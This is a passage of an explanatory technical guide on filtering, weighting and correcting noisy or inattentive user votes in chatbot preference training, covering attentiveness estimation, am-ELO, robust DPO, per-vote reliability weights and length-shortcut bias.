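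Filtering out random votes often brings at most a modest gain. When a company compares two similar models, removing these votes restores the size of the lead but leaves less data. If 70% of votes are careful, removing exactly the other 30% helps as much as collecting 43% more votes (1/0.7 = 1.43). If 95% are careful, even a perfect filter helps only as much as collecting about 5% more. Filtering out shortcut votes can help much more, because they cause a bias that collecting more votes doesn't correct.

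### Estimating each user's attentiveness

*Users as Annotators* proposes a way to find inattentive users from their votes alone. It draws one response from each of two models, A and B, where A is known to be better. Careful users should choose A more often than B, while users who vote at random choose each half the time. Developers usually draw both responses in a training comparison from the same model. Neither response is then better on average, so a user's choices don't indicate whether they are paying attention.

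The paper describes a user's behaviour with this formula:

P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of all people who would prefer A's response, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If p is 80%, a fully attentive user chooses A 80% of the time, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 chooses it 65% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness of 0 chooses it half the time. The same formula holds for all of a user's votes together if p is the average over their messages. The method therefore needs only the number of votes each user cast and how many went to A, not the text.

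To estimate attentiveness, the paper uses an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess about users in general, for example that 60% have an attentiveness of 0.9 and the rest 0.2. From each user's votes, it calculates the probability that the user belongs to each group. It then refits the guess to those probabilities, so the new share of attentive users is the average of the individual probabilities of being attentive. It repeats both steps until the figures barely change. The company can then keep only users who have, say, a 95% chance of exceeding a chosen level of attentiveness.

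As in Xing's model, votes alone can't separate users' attentiveness from the gap between the models, so the company also has to find out how often careful people prefer A. The paper suggests asking engineers or language experts to judge a few dozen comparisons. With 50 comparisons and a true preference of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. An error in this figure changes every user's estimated attentiveness but has little effect on their ranking. In the paper's simulations, knowing the exact figure barely improved the method's ability to find attentive users.

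### Results with simulated users

The researchers tested the filter on 400 simulated users, who cast 30 to 50 votes each. A reward model scored the two responses in each comparison. Each user voted for the higher-scoring response with a probability equal to their attentiveness, and otherwise voted at random. The researchers then trained chatbots with DPO, either on all the votes or only on votes from the 80% of users the filter ranked as most attentive.

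Filtering raised the chatbot's win rate against its starting model by 1 to 8 percentage points in all eight combinations of model, message set and user population. In one typical case, the rate rose from 63% to 67%.

These conditions favoured the method. The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, and the reward model that made their careful choices also judged the trained chatbots. All careless votes were random, but a real user who always picks the longer response could get past the filter. If A's response is longer in 80% of pairs, this user chooses A 80% of the time, as an attentive user might.

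The filter also needs a clear gap between the two models:

| Simulated preference for A | Win rate, all votes | Win rate, filtered | Win rate if true attentiveness were known |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When a company compares a new model with its predecessor, careful users may prefer the new one much less often than 74% of the time. If they prefer it 52% of the time, the company needs about 6,800 votes from one person to tell whether that person is careful or voting at random, with a 5% chance of error either way. At 74%, about 40 votes are enough. To use the method, the company may therefore have to show some users responses from a clearly weaker model.

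The method assumes that a person is equally attentive to every message, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Someone who reads short answers closely but skims long ones therefore gets a single middling estimate, and the filter keeps or drops all their votes together.

### How much a few votes reveal

Even with a clear gap between the responses, most users vote too rarely to be judged individually. Suppose 70% of users are attentive and agree with a trusted verdict, such as an expert's, 80% of the time. The other 30% vote at random and agree half the time. An attentive user has a 9.6% chance of agreeing on exactly one vote of three (3 × 0.8 × 0.2²), while a random voter has a 37.5% chance (3 × 0.5³). The probability that a user with this record is attentive is:

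(0.7 × 0.096)/(0.7 × 0.096 + 0.3 × 0.375) = 37%

The same calculation for other records gives:

| Votes that agree with the trusted verdict | Probability that the user is attentive |
|---|---:|
| 0 of 3 | 13% |
| 1 of 3 | 37% |
| 2 of 3 | 70% |
| 3 of 3 | 91% |
| 10 of 20 | 3% |
| 16 of 20 | 99% |

A user who agrees on two of three votes is as likely to be attentive as one who has never voted. If the company drops everyone whose probability of being attentive is below 50%, then after three votes per person it drops 10% of attentive users but only half of the random voters. The remaining users' later votes are worth only 3% more for comparing two similar models than everyone's would be. With 20 votes per person, the filter drops 3% of attentive users and 87% of random voters, and the gain is 31%.

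Few people cast as many as 20 votes. Scale AI reports that about 60% of Showdown users made three or fewer comparisons, and that users with fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of the total. A filter that applies only after a person has voted 20 times would therefore leave nearly all of the data unfiltered. In most products, people would have to vote even more times before the filter applied, because only some comparisons would come with a trusted verdict.

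The company also needs to use separate votes for judging users and comparing models. If everyone votes at random and the company keeps only users who agreed with the verdict on at least two of three votes, the remaining votes agree with the verdict 75% of the time. If the verdict usually favours model A, the filter gives A a lead even though the votes were random.

### Giving users different weights

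Weighting avoids a sharp cutoff between users who count and users who don't. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add a number for each voter to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-θ×(sA-sB)))

A voter's θ, which the paper calls ability, is high if the models' scores predict their votes well, close to zero if the votes look random, and negative if they usually contradict the scores. The method estimates everyone's ability and the scores together, and votes from people with low ability have little influence on the scores.

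Liu and colleagues tested a model that weighted voters differently on early data from Chatbot Arena. The full dataset had 33,000 votes from about 13,000 internet addresses. They excluded anyone with fewer than 50 votes, which left 4,321 votes from 42 voters. The weighted model predicted votes only slightly better than one that treated all voters alike (an AUC of 0.758 against 0.750, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

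The researchers also tested the method by altering some people's votes, and it identified these people with about 90% accuracy. But even the "random" alteration always changed a win into a tie or a loss, so these voters contradicted the original votes more often than someone flipping a coin would. People who really voted at random would have an ability near zero, which makes them harder to distinguish from careful people who disagree with the majority.

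*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the chance that each individual vote is correct, by combining the reliability of the person who cast it with the probability that the chatbot in training gives to their choice. If the chatbot gives the choice a 20% probability and the person is 90% reliable, the vote has a 69% chance of being correct. If the person is only 60% reliable, the chance falls to 27%. In that second case, training pushes the chatbot towards the recorded choice with a weight of 0.27 and towards the other response with a weight of 0.73. The person's new reliability is the average of these chances over all their votes.

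Cao and colleagues trained two models on preferences from 227 human annotators, and this method improved on DPO for both. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test in which a language model judges the answers, length-adjusted win rates rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for one model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for the other. This is better evidence than a simulation because the votes came from real people, although annotators are likely to be more careful than interrupted users. The method also uses the chatbot itself to decide which votes are wrong, and the researchers note that a badly misaligned starting model could lead it to favor the wrong ones.

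### Correcting for a known error rate

A company can also keep every vote and change the training method to allow for errors, which is easiest with DPO. For each of the two responses, DPO measures how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it since training began. The difference between these two measurements replaces the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a probability for the user's choice. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability.

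Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct this loss for votes that chance has reversed. If ε is the share of reversed votes, or flips, the corrected loss is:

((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice)/(1 − 2ε)

Suppose the chatbot gives the correct choice a probability of 75%. The ordinary loss is 0.288 if the user's vote is correct and 1.386 if it is flipped. If 20% of votes are flipped, the average loss rises from 0.288 to 0.507. The corrected loss is −0.079 for a correct vote and 1.753 for a flipped one, which averages to 0.288, the value without errors. The correction doesn't identify the wrong votes, but over many votes the errors' effects on the average loss cancel out.

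A random share r is equivalent to a flip rate of r/2, so a company with 40% random votes should set ε to 20%. The correction doesn't recover the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs without errors. Random votes increase the number of votes needed to compare two models by the same factor.

In one experiment, a small model learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preferences, 40% of them flipped. The reviews' average score for positive sentiment was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with DPO corrected for flips, the same as when the model was trained without flips. But the researchers knew the flip rate and had removed pairs without a clear winner. A company has to estimate its flip rate, and repeated pairs or planted tests may give only a rough figure.

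Later tests of robust DPO were less favourable. When Cao and colleagues trained on existing preference data without adding errors, robust DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on one model (28.1% against 28.5%) and clearly worse on the other (37.3% against 40.8%).

### Why a single rate misses shortcuts

A single flip rate assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. If users choose the longer response without reading, nearly all the errors occur on pairs where the shorter response is better.

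Suppose careful users choose the better response 80% of the time, 30% of votes simply go to the longer one, and the longer response is better in half of the pairs. The average flip rate is then 15%. A correction based on this rate gives:

| Pairs | Careful preference for the better response | Recorded votes for it | After correction with ε = 15% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Longer response is better | 80% | 86% | 101% |
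| Shorter response is better | 80% | 56% | 59% |
| Average | 80% | 71% | 80% |

The correction gets the average right but makes the length bias worse, widening the gap between the two kinds of pair from 30 to 43 percentage points. It also produces one estimate above 100%, which is impossible.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair of responses. Their method predicts the rate from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is, and how strongly the chatbot favours one over the other. It alternates between improving this prediction and training the chatbot. To test the method, the researchers flipped preferences according to such features and used only length to predict the flips. When they flipped 40% of the preferences in one dialogue dataset, the trained model favoured the right response in 98.8% of test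 pairs, compared with 58.6% for ordinary DPO and 56.8% for robust DPO.

The improvement is large, but the artificial errors closely matched the kind the method was built to find. The method also uses the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference in length, but not which response is longer. It can therefore account for users making more mistakes on long pairs, but not for their favouring the longer response. To correct for that preference, Xu and colleagues would have to add a feature showing whether the user chose the longer response, much as the style adjustment does for model scores.

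### Correcting individual votes

Newer methods estimate how reliable each vote is. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a small network to weight each vote using the scores that the chatbot being trained implicitly gives the two responses. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each vote a weight between 0 and 1. A vote with a weight of 1 counts fully, one with 0.5 has no effect, and one with 0 counts as a vote for the other response. The method lowers the weight only if the chatbot clearly favors the response the voter rejected.

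The researchers trained a small chatbot on about 20,000 preferences with random flips. They measured how often a reward model preferred its answers to those of a chatbot trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped data:

| Preferences flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO with the true flip rate | A weight for each vote |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
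| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

Finding flipped votes can't explain all of this improvement. The method caught only about 30% of the flips and reduced the weight of 11–13% of the correct votes. At best, half of the votes it flagged had been flipped. It also won 52.8% of comparisons when the researchers had flipped nothing, perhaps because it corrected errors in the original data or because lower weights improve training for some other reason.

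There is also a limit to what any method can learn from a single vote. Luo and colleagues consider someone who knows the true scores of both responses and must decide whether a vote was reversed, when reversal is as likely as not beforehand. This person will be wrong 20% of the time if careful users split 80–20 on the pair, and 40% of the time if they split 60–40. Discarding individual votes because they look wrong is therefore especially risky on close pairs.

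Shortcuts remain a problem for these methods. In a simulation where flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality, the error in the direction of the fitted preferences was 0.591 with ordinary training, 0.592 with robust DPO and 0.566 with a weight for each vote, compared with 0.153 with correct labels. A company that suspects a shortcut should measure it directly, for example with the padding experiment, instead of expecting a general method for noisy votes to remove it.

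### Careful users whom a filter removes

The main objection to filtering is that it can remove careful users whose preferences are unusual. Suppose model A is better than B at writing code but no better at writing poems. A careful user who only asks for poems will choose A about half the time. If that user votes for A in 10 of 20 comparisons, the earlier calculation gives them a 3% chance of being attentive, and the filter drops them.

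*Users as Annotators* suggests grouping users by the subjects they ask about and estimating the preference for A separately in each group. That would help the poetry user, but not someone whose tastes differ from those of the rest of their group. For example, 80% of careful users might choose A 60% of the time, while the other 20% want shorter answers and choose it only 30% of the time. A's true win rate is then 54%. If the filter removes that 20% for disagreeing too often, A's measured win rate rises to 60%, and the company loses the evidence that a fifth of its careful users want shorter answers.

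Weighting users by ability has a milder form of the same problem. Liu and colleagues prove that, when two people judge the same comparisons, the one whose votes are more consistent with the overall ranking gets the higher estimated ability. They acknowledge that this is a narrow measure of ability.

Planted off-topic responses are a fairer test than a filter based on ordinary disagreements, because people who like short answers will still reject them. But many skimmers will reject them too, so this test removes fewer careless users.

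Filtering by speed removes votes from fast readers and votes on easy pairs, which can also change the result. In the earlier example of 1,000 careful votes, a ten-second limit flagged half of the 200 votes on obvious pairs and 5% of the 800 on close ones. If A wins 90% of the votes on obvious pairs and half of those on close pairs, removing the flagged votes lowers its win rate from 58% to 54.7%.

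Keeping every vote also favors some groups over others, because groups that cast more random votes have less influence on the result. The company can correct for this without dropping anyone by estimating the share r of each group's votes that are random and dividing A's lead in that group by 1 − r. The margin of error grows by the same factor, which is 2.5 if 60% of the votes are random. This correction is more practical than filtering individuals when most people have voted only a few times, but it doesn't work for shortcut votes.

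### Checking a filter before using it

The company should compare the votes that a filter keeps with those it drops, by task, language and device. If the filter drops 10% of votes from English conversations and 35% from Turkish ones, it may be removing votes from users who are slower or less typical rather than careless. Reweighting the remaining votes can restore each language's share of the total, but it can't recover the preferences of careful Turkish speakers whose votes the filter removed.

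Planted pairs that weren't used to set up the filter can show whether it removes the right people. Suppose the users it drops still reject an off-topic response in 94% of tests. If careful users always reject it, only about 12% of the dropped users' votes are random, so most of the votes the filter removes are probably useful. The filter may still be removing people who vote by length, which the company can check by showing padded responses to both dropped and kept users.

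A company can also check its filter by repeatedly removing the same number of users at random and recalculating the ranking each time. If the ranking changes about as much as it did with the filter, the change may come from having fewer votes. The company should choose its rule before it sees which model benefits, and keep the original votes so it can report the result with and without the filter.
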